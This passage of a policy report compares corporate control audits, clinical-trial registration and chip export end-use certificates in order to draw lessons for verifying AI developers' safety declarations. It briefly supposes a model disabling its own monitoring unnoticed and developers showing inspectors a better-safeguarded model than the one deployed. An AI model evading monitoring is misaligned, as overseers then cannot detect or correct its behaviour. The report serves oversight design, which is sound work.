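*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), by the same three researchers, examines who exposed known frauds at large companies between 1996 and 2004. Excluding frauds that the companies revealed themselves, employees exposed about 17 per cent, journalists and industry regulators about 13 per cent each, auditors about 10 per cent and the SEC about 7 per cent. In healthcare, where employees can often claim a reward under the False Claims Act, they exposed 41 per cent. People whose job was to find fraud exposed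 less of it than people who came across it in other work. These figures understate what auditors achieve, because auditors also prevent fraud. But they suggest that a law that pays for AI auditors and neglects employees would leave many false safety declarations unexposed.

### Looser rules for public companies

In May 2026 the SEC proposed to exempt another 1,596 companies from the control audit, about 60 per cent of those that still need one. The proposal would raise the threshold from $75 million to $2 billion of public float, and no company would need the audit until it had reported to the SEC for five years. The proposal was still pending at the end of October.

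The SEC argues that the companies still covered hold about 93.5 per cent of the market's value and that the newly exempt ones would save money. In a sample of 98 companies that lost their exemption, the median audit bill rose by about $219,000. The SEC also notes that fewer than 6 per cent of exempt companies voluntarily bought a control audit in 2024. It takes this as a sign that most managers think the audit costs more than it is worth to their company, though it acknowledges that managers may ignore the benefits to others. That caveat matters even more for AI, because most of the people a dangerous model could harm are not the developer's customers or shareholders.

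Georgiev (2026), a law professor who wrote to the SEC to oppose the proposal, points out that the five-year rule would exempt some very large companies. GE Vernova, a power equipment maker with a public float of $144 billion, already has its controls audited, but the audit would no longer be required because General Electric spun the company off only recently. A frontier developer that listed its shares under this rule would also be exempt from the audit requirement for five years, whatever its size.

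The regulator of auditors has also had an uncertain two years. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have abolished it and given its work to the SEC, but the Senate dropped that provision. A new standard for how audit firms control the quality of their own work was due to take effect in December 2025, but the regulator postponed it by a year. Bramwell (2026), in *SEC Approval of QC 1000 Amendments a 'Significant Milestone for the PCAOB'*, reports that the SEC approved an amended version in November 2026, to take effect on 15 December. Audit firms still need oversight. The regulator found that the auditor had gathered too little evidence for its opinion in 39 per cent of the audits it inspected in 2024. Inspectors pick many of these audits because they look risky, so the average audit is probably better.

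### How far the comparison with AI holds

Accountants measure in dollars and follow long-established rules for counting them. Auditors may disagree about when a sale counts as revenue, but they can confirm a company's cash balance with its bank. AI developers have no such unit for safety. When OpenAI writes that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" a risk, an auditor can't look up how much risk remains or compare it with the amount Google tolerates. Narrower claims, such as the number of test runs, are more like entries in financial accounts.

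A developer's claim that its safeguards work is more like a control report than a profit figure, because both are judgements about whether precautions would catch a serious failure. This is discouraging, because Rice and Weber found many missed warnings in control reports, even though managers and auditors had a written definition of a material weakness to apply. Under the White House accord, each company writes its own standards, so an auditor could confirm that a developer had met its standard without learning whether the standard was any good.

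A definition of "material weakness" for AI developers would help. A developer might have to report one if, for example, there was a reasonable possibility that a model could disable its monitoring for an hour without anyone noticing. Experts would disagree about the one-hour threshold, but an auditor could at least test for it.

False accounts also tend to cause a company trouble eventually, because invented profits provide no cash to pay its bills. A company that finds a material error must restate its accounts, and researchers can count the restatements. A false claim about a safeguard may do no visible harm until somebody defeats the safeguard, and developers have no general duty to restate a system card. Such a duty would give researchers a record like the one Rice and Weber used, and let them check which developers' declarations had been accurate.

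The SEC can leave thousands of small companies unaudited and still cover most of the money at risk, because a false report from a company with a float of $50 million can cost its outside shareholders roughly $50 million at most. An AI developer's revenue doesn't limit the harm its model could do, so the revenue threshold in the state AI laws is harder to defend than the SEC's exemption.

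## Evidence from clinical trial registration

Financial accounts cover a year that is already over and follow rules the company didn't write. A developer that tests its own model, by contrast, chooses what to measure and what result counts as safe, and it can change both after seeing the results. Medical researchers once had the same freedom, but journals and governments have limited it by making them declare their plans in a public registry.

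Suppose a company wants to test a drug on people with heart disease. Before recruiting them, it registers an expected completion date and a primary outcome, the measure that will decide whether the drug worked, such as the number of heart attacks within two years. After the trial, it has a fixed time to post the results. Because the registration is public, anyone can see if the company publishes nothing, or publishes a paper about chest pain after promising to count heart attacks.

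A drug that does nothing has about a 2.5 per cent chance of showing a statistically significant benefit on any one measure by luck. If researchers take 20 unrelated measures, the chance that at least one shows a benefit is

1 − 0.975²⁰ = 0.40

A company that can choose its primary outcome after seeing the results has a two in five chance of reporting a success with a useless drug, even if every number in its paper is correct.

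Companies have also hidden whole trials. Sim and Detmer (2005) recall in *Beyond Trial Registration* that GlaxoSmithKline paid $2.5 million in 2004 to settle a lawsuit over suppressed results showing that its antidepressant Paxil increased suicidal thoughts in children.

### What sponsors have to declare

In 2004 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose members include *The Lancet*, announced that its journals would consider a trial for publication only if the researchers had registered it before enrolling the first patient. The rule applied to trials that began from July 2005. It is easy to enforce, because an editor can look up the registration and reject the paper if the trial was not registered in time, but it gives nobody a reason to publish a disappointing result.

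In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Amendments Act of 2007 requires a trial's sponsor, the company or institution in charge, to register the trial on the public website ClinicalTrials.gov within 21 days of enrolling the first patient. The sponsor must post the results within a year of the last measurement of the primary outcome, but can get more time, for example while a product awaits approval. The Act covers most trials linked to the United States that test medicines or medical devices regulated by the FDA, but it exempts the earliest, smallest ones.

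For a decade, sponsors and researchers disagreed about which trials the Act covered. A rule that took effect in 2017 settled most of this by linking each condition for coverage to a field in the registry entry. *Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.Gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) points out that sponsors are responsible for keeping their own entries accurate, so a sponsor whose outdated entry makes a trial look overdue is in breach even if the trial isn't overdue.

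Staff at the National Library of Medicine, which runs the registry, review results before posting them. They look for gaps, contradictions and obvious errors, such as more patients finishing a trial than started it. This review is useful, but staff don't see the patients' records, so they can't verify the results, and an invented but plausible figure would pass.

### How many results arrive

DeVito and colleagues downloaded the whole registry repeatedly from March 2018 to September 2019, without special access, and used its data fields to identify every trial whose results were due. Sponsors had posted results on time for 1,722 of these 4,209 trials, or 40.9 per cent. The share rose to 63.8 per cent when late results were included, and the remaining 1,523 trials had no results posted. The on-time share had not improved since July 2018.

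After adjusting for other differences between trials, DeVito and colleagues found that the odds of reporting results on time were about three times as high for companies as for universities and hospitals. Trials sponsored by the US government did worst, with 31.4 per cent reporting on time. Large sponsors with many trials were far more reliable than small ones, probably because they employ people to keep track of deadlines.

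This suggests that many breaches are due to neglect. In *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn't*, Wicks and Clissold (2026) blame missed deadlines, staff turnover and sponsors that no longer exist. They are lawyers who write for people in the industry, so they may be charitable. The FDA's commissioner at the time, Marty Makary, accused companies of suppressing unfavourable results "far too often". DeVito and colleagues' data partly support Makary too, because once a trial was overdue, a company was more likely than other sponsors to leave it unreported. A missed deadline shows that a sponsor broke the rule, but finding out why requires other evidence.

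### Outcomes that changed on the way to publication

Researchers can report a trial's results on time and still depart from their plan. In *Comparison of Registered and Published Primary Outcomes in Randomized Controlled Trials*, Sylvain Mathieu, Isabelle Boutron and colleagues (2009) examined 323 published trials in three medical specialties. Researchers had registered only 147 of them before the trial ended and with a clear primary outcome. In 46 of those, the published primary outcome differed from the registered one. Mathieu and colleagues could judge the effect of the change in 23 cases, and in 19 it favoured a statistically significant result. If researchers had switched outcomes for innocent reasons, such as an impractical measurement, the changes should not have favoured significant results so often.

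A later project, *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019), tried to correct such papers as they came out. It checked new trials in five leading journals, all of which had endorsed a guideline requiring authors to explain any change of outcome. According to *Influence of peer review on the reporting of primary outcome(s)*, the reports of the 67 trials left out 354 prespecified outcomes and added 357 new ones without disclosure, more than five of each per trial. These counts include secondary outcomes, so they don't mean that every trial reached the wrong conclusion.

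The COMPare team sent correction letters about 58 of the 67 trials, and the journals published 23 of them. Editors at *Annals of Internal Medicine* objected that the team had ignored many protocols and amendments dated after a trial began. The objection is fair where researchers changed the plan before seeing any data. But readers can't judge whether a change was innocent if the paper doesn't mention it, and the journals had promised to make authors report such changes. The evidence was public in every case, yet the editors and reviewers had either not compared the documents or not objected to the discrepancies.

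Some researchers also register trials too late for the comparison to mean much. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* found that only 64 per cent of 1,091 trials with primary completion dates from 2014 to 2017 had been registered in advance.

### Fewer successes after registration

If registration stops researchers from picking their best outcome, the share of successful trials should fall. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, looked for such a fall in 55 large trials of drugs or dietary supplements for heart disease and related conditions, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute.

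| | Published before 2000 | Published from 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 30 | 25 |
| Registered before publication | 0 | 25 |
| Significant benefit on the primary outcome | 17 (57%) | 2 (8%) |
| No significant effect | 12 | 22 |
| Significant harm | 1 | 1 |

The drop is too large to put down to chance, but registration may not have caused it. The later trials were all registered and the earlier ones were not, so anything else that changed around 2000 could also explain the difference. Kaplan and Irvin ruled out some alternatives. Researchers compared the treatment with a placebo about as often in both periods, so the later drugs weren't tested against stronger treatments. Companies helped to fund or supply nearly all the later trials, which should have produced more successes, if anything.

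Other explanations are harder to dismiss. Companies may have been developing fewer effective heart drugs, and patients in later trials were probably getting better standard care, which left less room for a new drug to help. Large trials also often find no significant benefit. Only 33 of the 120 very large trials in *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* significantly favoured the treatment on the primary outcome.

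Another problem is that most of the later trials were registered after they began. ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000, and 18 of the 25 had received their first funding before then. Their researchers registered before publication, but some could still have changed the outcome measure before registering.

The best evidence that registration had an effect is that 12 of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. Without a declared outcome, researchers could have presented those benefits as the main finding, and the share of successes might have looked much as it did before 2000. Seven of the 30 earlier papers had named no primary outcome. Registration therefore probably explains part of the fall, but these trials don't show how much.

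### A daily fine that nobody has paid

Under the 2007 Act, the FDA first sends a sponsor a pre-notice asking it to correct a suspected breach. If the sponsor doesn't, the agency can send a formal Notice of Noncompliance. A sponsor that still hasn't corrected the breach after 30 days can be fined more than $10,000 a day. After another 100 days, the fines could total more than $1 million, California's maximum for one violation of SB 53.

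Between 2013 and April 2026, the FDA sent 232 pre-notices and eight formal notices, according to Wicks and Clissold. TranspariMED, a group that campaigns for the release of trial results, reported in May 2026 that the agency had never imposed a fine (*FDA prods more than 2,200 companies and universities*). According to Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*, the FDA responded to a petition for tougher enforcement by agreeing to publish its pre-notices, but it refused to impose fines, citing its discretion.

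The warnings seem to have had some effect on the few sponsors that got them. The FDA followed up only about 3 per cent of its pre-notices with a formal notice, which may mean that most recipients posted their results, or that the agency rarely checked. FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov*, the agency's list of formal notices, lists no fines and shows a response letter in six of the eight cases, three and a half to ten months after the notice.

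In March 2026 the FDA tried a cheaper method and emailed more than 2,200 companies and researchers about over 3,000 trials. It estimated that 29.6 per cent of the trials very likely to fall under the law had no results in the registry. TranspariMED had suggested the mass mailing and expected it to produce hundreds of missing results. Holly Fernandez Lynch of the University of Pennsylvania thought the agency should "just drop the hammer" and impose fines. Duchesnay and Addex received noncompliance letters in October (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*).

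Part of the difficulty is deciding who has broken the law. TranspariMED explains that the FDA has to go through the files on each trial to establish whether the Act applies. Despite the 2017 rule, the agency therefore can't easily produce a definite list of offenders. An independent tracker's figure for the share of missing results is 21.5 per cent, eight percentage points below the FDA's estimate.

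The 21.5 per cent is an improvement on the 36.2 per cent that DeVito and colleagues found missing in 2019. Some of the improvement may only reflect late results that have come in since then, but public attention may also have helped. The Bennett Institute's *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*, a website from the University of Oxford, ranks sponsors and compares the fines the government could have imposed with those it has collected. Sponsors that care about their reputation have a reason to stay off the overdue list, but other sponsors have had little else to fear.

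### Rankings and reminders in Europe

European authorities told sponsors to post results within 12 months of a trial's end, with a final deadline of December 2016 for older trials, but they attached no formal penalty. In *Compliance with requirement to report results on the EU Clinical Trials Register*, Goldacre, DeVito and colleagues (2018) found results for 49.5 per cent of the 7,274 trials whose results were due. Companies had reported 68.1 per cent of theirs, while universities and other non-commercial sponsors had reported 11 per cent. The register also lacked a completion date for 29 per cent of the trials marked as finished in every country, so nobody could tell whether their results were late.

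The researchers launched a public website that ranked sponsors and updated the figures every month. Regulators in six countries later began contacting sponsors about missing results, which TranspariMED called "remarkably successful", according to RAPS's *Euro Roundup*. Four other agencies appeared to be doing little or nothing.

A stricter EU law took effect in 2022, with a new registry. National regulators in seven countries gained the power to fine sponsors up to €250,000, according to Health Action International's *Clinical Trial Regulation in Europe* (2022). Bruckner, who founded TranspariMED, led a study of the first 234 trials whose results were due under the law, and summarises it in *Half of clinical trials of medicines in Europe violate new transparency law*. Sponsors had reported results on time for 116 trials and late for 20, and the other 98 had no substantive results. Bruckner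 also found 47 supposed results documents that lacked either the number of participants or data on all the primary outcomes, and regulators had apparently never opened these files.

After health groups complained, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) added automatic email reminders and began publishing the share of missing results. *European Medicines Agency takes multiple steps to improve clinical trial reporting* (Bruckner, 2026) reports that this share is now below 10 per cent. This figure is not directly comparable with the 98 missing results out of 234, because more trials have come due since and because EMA appears to count whether a document exists, while Bruckner's team read the documents. If all 47 inadequate documents belonged to the 98 trials, counting every document as a result would have cut the missing share from 42 to 22 per cent without any new results. The reminders may well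 have worked, but a sponsor can satisfy EMA's measure by uploading an empty report.

Registration has made breaches of the rules easy to find. A few researchers could list the overdue trials of thousands of sponsors, which no outsider could do for the safety tests of a single AI developer. But many sponsors still missed the deadline and many authors changed their outcomes, even though anyone could check the records. Someone also has to read the entries and penalize those who break their word.

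### Registering an AI evaluation

An AI developer could register its evaluation plan before it tests a model, and the registry would keep every version of the plan. An entry for a test of safeguards might look like the following invented example.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Registered | 1 March 2027; testing starts on 8 March |
| Model | The version intended for release; the developer files its digital fingerprint by 7 March |
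| Question | Do the safeguards stop people from getting help with biological weapons? |
| Test | 400 forbidden requests, each submitted once; the list is secret, but its fingerprint is in the registry |
| Primary outcome | Number of requests that produce usable help, as judged by two outside biologists |
| Threshold | 8 or fewer is a pass |
| If the model fails | No release until the developer changes the safeguards, registers a new test and passes it |
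| Secondary outcome | Share of harmless biology questions that the model refuses |
| Results due | The day of release or 7 June 2027, whichever comes first, even if the developer abandons the model |

A digital fingerprint is a short code that a computer calculates from a file. Changing the file changes the code, but nobody can work out the file's contents from the code. The developer can therefore keep dangerous questions secret and later prove to an auditor that it used the list it registered.

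Suppose the biologists find that 14 requests produced usable help. The model has failed, and the developer can't present the refusal rate as the main result without contradicting its own entry. The developer can improve the safeguards and register another test, but the first result stays on record. If it posts nothing, the entry becomes overdue on 8 June, and the public can find out without a leak.

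The threshold may still be too lenient. But if a developer registered 100 as a pass, experts could object to it before the test instead of arguing about the result afterwards.

Secret rehearsals are a bigger problem for AI than for medicine. A drug company can't easily run a large trial in secret before registering it, because the trial needs hundreds of patients and an ethics committee's approval. An AI developer could run 400 requests over a weekend and register the test on Monday. Safeguards with a true failure rate of 3 per cent have about a 15 per cent chance of passing this test by luck. If the developer ran the test five times, with fresh requests each time, it would have a 56 per cent chance of passing at least once, and it could then register a version it had already passed. An outside laboratory could prevent this by writing the requests and releasing them only after the developer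 had registered the test.

The registry should also avoid the exemptions that make the American trial law hard to enforce. If every model above a computing threshold needed an entry, the website could automatically mark a result as overdue and start a daily charge. New York already imposes a daily charge when a large developer fails to correct false ownership details. With only a few dozen models at first, the regulator's staff could read every plan and compare it with the results.

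## Evidence from export control end-use certificates

An end-use certificate is a buyer's signed statement of who will use the goods, where and for what. A company that buys restricted AI chips usually gives this statement privately to the seller, whereas the sponsor of a clinical trial posts its promises on a public website, where anyone can compare them with the results. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China because it considers them useful to China's armed forces, so a buyer who wants to send them there without a licence has to lie to someone in the process.

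### One shipment, from order to inspection

Suppose that in 2025 a company in Malaysia orders 100 servers with Nvidia chips from an American manufacturer. The manufacturer first works out whether it needs an export licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that enforces these controls. That depends largely on where the servers are going, and the manufacturer relies on the buyer to tell it. Shipments to China required a licence, while those to Malaysia did not, so a buyer who falsely named Malaysia avoided the government's review as well as the restriction. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) describes a Los Angeles case of this kind, in which the papers named Malaysia or Singapore and looked valid when the goods left.

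If a sale needs a licence, officials at the Bureau of Industry and Security decide mostly from documents that the exporter and buyer supply. According to the Bureau's *Annual Report to Congress*, they processed about 30,500 applications in 2025 and took 62 days on average. In the fiscal year that ended that September, the Bureau carried out only 54 checks before shipment, about one for every 565 applications.

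The buyer then signs the certificate, and the manufacturer relies on it. American rules mostly allow this. An exporter doesn't have to verify a customer's statements unless it notices a warning sign, such as an order that doesn't fit the customer's business or a customer who won't discuss how it will use the goods. The exporter can't ignore such signs or deliberately avoid learning of them.

Warning signs helped stop one recent sale. In October 2023 Tommy Shad English, supposedly acting for a company in Thailand, ordered 750 servers for about $170 million, according to the Justice Department's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged*. English signed a certificate stating that the servers were not going to China, which prosecutors allege was false. The seller had already taken more than $20 million when English asked it to copy two partners into emails about its compliance review.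 The seller noticed that one partner's company was Chinese and that nobody from the Thai company was included. The chipmaker then tried and failed to verify the Thai user, and the sale fell through.

Customs officers rely on the exporter's description of goods leaving the country. In Operation Gatekeeper, an investigation that Houston prosecutors announced in December 2025, Alan Hao Hsu looked at a batch of chips in North Carolina and then sent papers that falsely described them as "Computer Servers", according to the local news site Covering Katy. The chips went to Singapore and then Hong Kong. Officials can't open every box, though three months later they did stop a shipment of 32 chips in Atlanta.

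After delivery, the Malaysian company might resell the servers or rent them out. American rules still forbid the next owner to send them to China without a licence, but that owner has signed nothing for the manufacturer, and the manufacturer may not know that the servers have moved. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) reports that a CBS News investigation found that some Chinese-owned companies based in the United States had leased or sold advanced chips to other firms in Southeast Asia.

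Finally, an inspector from the manufacturer or the US government may visit. This is the first time anyone compares the certificate with the servers, but the buyer can stage what the inspector sees. A company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers from the American manufacturer Super Micro in 2024 and 2025, and many of them were sent to China in unmarked boxes, according to the Justice Department's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*. Prosecutors allege that the conspirators filled warehouses with thousands of "dummy" servers, which were non-working replicas. Super Micro's compliance team visited in August 2025 and recorded 2,107 servers. According to the indictment, one auditor was away, staying with a buyer.

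That December, a camera recorded the broker Willy Sun and others using a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers just before a Commerce Department inspection. Prosecutors also allege that Sun answered questions while posing as an assistant at the buyer's law firm.

Counting boxes and reading stickers relies on evidence that the buyer controls. Inspectors learn more by switching servers on. If a share f of the servers are dummies and inspectors try n of them at random, the chance that they find no dummy is

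(1 − f)ⁿ

If all the servers are dummies, inspectors will discover the fraud by switching on just one. If only a tenth are dummies, inspectors who switch on 44 servers chosen at random will miss the fraud less than 1 per cent of the time.

### Why the buyer has little to lose

A buyer abroad may be out of reach of American police and courts, and the company that signs may exist only on paper. In a case in Tampa, the alleged buyer of chips bound for China was a firm called Janford Realtor, which had never completed a property deal. Buyers can also try again under another company's name. After the $170 million order failed, English allegedly signed a new certificate for a second Thai company and tried to buy 500 more servers.

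Fines do little to deter such buyers. The Free Press Journal's *US Goes All-In On Export Controls, Bigger Fines, Tougher Enforcement* reports that the maximum is twice the value of the sale or about $374,000, and that a senior enforcement official considers this too low. Suppose a company buys servers for $10 million and resells them in China for $15 million. By the incentive formula, a $20 million fine cancels the $5 million gain if the company has at least a one-in-four chance of paying it. But if the company has only $100,000 left when investigators arrive, that is the most it can lose, so lying is profitable even if exposure is certain. A higher maximum wouldn't change this. Prison is a stronger deterrent, but only for people the police can arrest.

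Honest buyers usually want to keep buying, so they have a reason to protect their reputation, but a smuggler can make a large profit before anyone investigates. In the Super Micro case, servers worth at least $510 million allegedly went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. That exceeds the total penalties for export violations that year, which the Bureau puts at about $324 million.

The seller doesn't always want to know the truth either, since it earns money from the sale. *Exposure of Major Chinese-Linked Chip Smuggling Operations Shows Limits of Industry Self-Policing* (2026), published by the Washington think tank FDD, uses the Super Micro case to argue that companies can't be left to police themselves. The case supports that conclusion where insiders take part, because prosecutors accuse a co-founder and the head of the Taiwan office of helping to deceive the company's compliance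 staff. The Thai order suggests that company checks can work when the people making the sale are not part of the deception.

### How many buyers get a visit

The Bureau made 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in fiscal year 2025, nearly all of them after shipment. Officers at American embassies and consulates made about 88 per cent of them. Axios (2025) reported that there were only 12 such officers in June 2025, when the Bureau wanted money for 30. With 12 officers, each would have made about 135 checks a year, or more than two a week, across several countries and every kind of controlled product.

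These visits may rarely have concerned AI chips. In 2023 the Bureau made over 1,500 checks, and Kurland (2024), one of its enforcement officials, told senators that the overwhelming majority targeted Russian and Iranian attempts to evade the rules.

Staff numbers have grown since. In *FY27 BIS Budget* (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau, put the number of enforcement officials overseas at 25 and asked Congress to pay for 65. He also asked for 669 enforcement positions in total, up from 299, because the present staff were "spread too thin" and had more leads than they could follow. Some of this is the usual budget pleading, but the number of checks supports the claim that staff are overstretched.

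The Bureau's summary of its enforcement work gives the number of checks but not how many had unfavourable results. The State Department publishes that figure for Blue Lantern, its programme for checking the buyers of American arms. In fiscal year 2025 it closed more than 350 cases and found 27 per cent of them unfavourable, according to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. In 2019 officials found inconsistencies or facts they couldn't verify in more than 40 per cent of cases, the firm reported at the time.

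An unfavourable result doesn't prove that the buyer sent the goods elsewhere. The most common reason in 2025 was that somebody refused to cooperate, in 55 cases. In 20 cases officials couldn't confirm that the buyer had ordered or received the goods, and in nine they couldn't confirm that the foreign company existed. The 27 per cent doesn't apply to all arms sales, because officials use a watch list of about 295,000 names to choose whom to check. The regional figures are too volatile to mean much. The unfavourable share in South and Central Asia rose from 17 to 50 per cent in a year, but the region accounted for only about 16 of the new checks.

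Audits have found weaknesses in these programmes. GAO found that staff who promote American exports were also carrying out some of the Commerce Department's checks on firearms buyers. An official could introduce a foreign gun distributor to American sellers and later have to judge whether that distributor was honest. Neither agency had guidance on how to separate the two duties. GAO also found that the Bureau had grown from 403 funded positions in 2013 to 585 in 2024 without a long-term plan for how many people it needed.

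Governments may not act on the breaches they discover. *U.S. Arms Transfers* (GAO, 2025) examines what happens when foreign governments misuse American weapons or pass them on. In February 2025, the Defense Department was tracking more than 150 possible violations. The State Department had reported three to Congress since 2019, and it could not show GAO that it had decided whether most of the others legally had to be reported.

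### Where the chip cases stand

The table gives the main American prosecutions as of early December 2026. Apart from the guilty pleas, these are allegations.

| Case | Goods | What the buyers or exporters allegedly claimed | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operation Gatekeeper, Houston | Chips worth at least $160 million | The goods were generic computer parts, or the customers were in places that needed no licence | Hsu and his company pleaded guilty in October 2025; prosecutors charged two others |
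| Super Micro servers, New York | Servers worth about $2.5 billion | A company in Southeast Asia was the end user | Sun has pleaded guilty; co-founder Wally Liaw denies the charges; Steven Chang of the Taiwan office is at large |
| Thai orders, Georgia | 750 servers for $170 million, then 500 more; neither sale completed | Thai companies were the end users | Prosecutors charged English and two others in March 2026 |
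| Earthmade Computer, California | Servers worth $300 million | The servers were going to Malaysia and Singapore | Greg Lui, who ran the company, faces up to 20 years in prison |
| Janford Realtor, Tampa | Nvidia chips | A property company was the buyer | Charges announced in November 2025 |

In Gatekeeper, workers at American warehouses also allegedly replaced Nvidia's labels with ones naming an invented company, "SANDKYAN", according to the Justice Department's *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network*. More than $50 million came from China to pay for the scheme. Such payments are a second source of evidence and are harder for a buyer to fake than a certificate.

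Sun's guilty plea in October 2026 is the firmest evidence so far in the Super Micro case. *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sun admitted four counts, including conspiracy to break export controls. Liaw is due in court in May 2027, and Sun's sentencing is set for that September. Super Micro is not a defendant and says its current senior leaders did not know about the scheme.

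Earthmade allegedly sent its servers without licences in 2023 and 2024, according to CNA's *US arrests man over alleged smuggling* (2026). *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison* (Uko, 2026) describes the false paperwork. The arrest came roughly two years after the last shipments, and prosecution cannot recover the servers.

In August 2026, Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people, including a senior Nvidia manager and Super Micro employees, in a case involving 130 servers with advanced Nvidia chips, according to China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026). The prosecutors allege that 74 of the servers reached China.

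Officials have been slower with Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company and Nvidia customer. Commerce Department investigators began to examine it in 2024, according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026), and no charges are public. The US government blacklisted the company in November 2026 over concerns that it was helping to smuggle Nvidia chips to China, according to The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang’s Nvidia comeback tour takes him to a hostile Congress* (2026). Nvidia denies allowing anyone to evade the controls. If the concerns are right, Megaspeed had about two years to keep helping the smuggling after officials first became suspicious.

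### What governments have added to the certificate

Governments can also examine the buyer in advance. Under a "validated end-user" authorisation, a named foreign company can receive certain goods without a licence for each shipment. In return, it gives the government details of its business, keeps records and agrees to admit inspectors. This works well with a large company that plans to buy for years, because it could lose every later shipment over a single lie.

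An honest buyer can still lose this status, though. In September 2025 the Bureau revoked authorisations that had let Korean- and Taiwanese-owned chip factories in China import American equipment without licences. It called them a loophole that the previous administration had left open. Buyers have less reason to protect their privileges by telling the truth if a change of policy could remove them anyway.

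Inspection rights also need a penalty for refusal. Since 2022, the Bureau's policy has been to put a company on a public "Unverified List" if the company's government blocks a check for 60 days, and to consider blacklisting it after another 60 days. An established company would lose suppliers, but a shell company could close and reopen under a new name.

On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department announced that exports of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil would also need licences, unless the buyer has its headquarters in the United States. Smugglers could then no longer avoid government review before export by naming Malaysia as the destination. Given CBS's findings about Chinese-owned companies based in America, they may use the headquarters exception instead, unless officials check who owns the buyer as well as where it is based.

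Licences can also reduce the incentive to lie, because a buyer who can get a chip legally has less to gain from a false certificate. By July 2026, Nvidia's H200, one of the chips in the Gatekeeper case, had begun to ship to China legally, according to Legis1, which covers Congress. When the United States allows such sales, however, it gives up some of what the control was meant to achieve.

A newer idea is to have the chip itself report where it is. A computer at a known place sends the chip a question, and the chip replies with a code that only it can produce. No signal travels faster than light, so the time t between question and answer sets a limit on how far away the chip can be:

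distance ≤ (speed of light × t) / 2

If a chip answers a computer in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it is within 1,500 kilometres. The nearest Chinese province, Hainan, is about 2,000 kilometres away, so the chip isn't in China. A slow answer doesn't show where the chip is, because a busy network can delay the reply from a nearby chip. A chip in China can't speed up its reply to appear closer, so a cheat would have to extract the secret that produces the code and put it in a machine near Singapore.

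The dummy servers would have failed this test because a replica can't produce the code. But the test can't show who is using a chip. If a Chinese company rented servers in Malaysia over the internet, every location reading would still be correct.

The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require exported AI chips to have protection of this kind. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026. In November, negotiators were considering whether to include it in the annual defence bill, whose final text was due in December.

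The bill is weaker than its name suggests. It would accept facility inspections, company attestations or location signals, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The Commerce Department would choose among them, so it could respond to false declarations by asking for company attestations, which are also declarations.

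The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's staff told him privately that they could do the tracking. Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond when MIT Technology Review asked about this account. It already sells a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres and could indicate which country the chips are in, so it is hard to accept that the simplest version is infeasible. It is less certain that location checks would hold up against a determined smuggler. Nvidia has also warned that remote "kill switches" and back doors would give hackers a way into its chips. That is a serious objection to a switch that turns a chip off, but a weaker one to a chip that only responds to a location check.

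Others think the bill requires too little. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that the bill mentions only "periodic" inspections, which give a buyer time to prepare, and that it gives the government up to a year to introduce the first requirement. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the hair dryer supports the first objection. Foster plans a stricter bill in 2027 under which an advanced chip would need a licence to operate, and somebody would have to verify the licence before the chip could connect.

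### Which lessons apply to AI developers

A frontier developer is much easier to hold to its word than a chip buyer. Regulators know who the few leading companies are, and most of these companies have offices, staff and bank accounts in the United States. Each also expects to release another model, so it can't disappear after making a false declaration. The Bureau has shown that it can impose large penalties on such companies. In February 2026 it announced a $252 million settlement with Applied Materials, an established American maker of chip equipment, over illegal exports to a blacklisted company. Fines could therefore deter OpenAI or Google if legislators made them large enough, even though they wouldn't deter a Malaysian shell company.

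The shortage of inspectors would also matter less in checking AI developers' declarations. Twelve officers can't monitor thousands of buyers in 73 countries, but each could spend months on a single developer. They would need different skills, and the question would be harder than where a server is. Because signals can't travel faster than light, a server's response time limits how far away it can be, but no similar physical law limits how dangerous a model can be.

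The dummy servers are a relevant warning for AI inspections, because a developer could similarly give inspectors a model with stronger safeguards than the one its customers or staff use, or clean up its test environment shortly before they arrive. Inspectors would need to choose for themselves which copy to test and when. They also couldn't assume that a developer's compliance team knew the truth, since Super Micro's team apparently believed it had counted 2,107 real servers.

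Regulators should also be wary of letting a declaration determine whether any review takes place. Naming Malaysia as the destination kept a shipment out of the licensing system, much as a developer's low estimate of its computing use can keep it outside the state AI laws.

Some developers are as hard for American officials to reach as the buyers are. A Chinese company with no office or money in the United States can publish a powerful model for anyone to download. California's law may apply to the company, but the state would struggle to collect a fine from it or inspect its records. American officials would have to test the model themselves after its release, when it was too late to recall it.

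## How audits and technical checks verify a declaration

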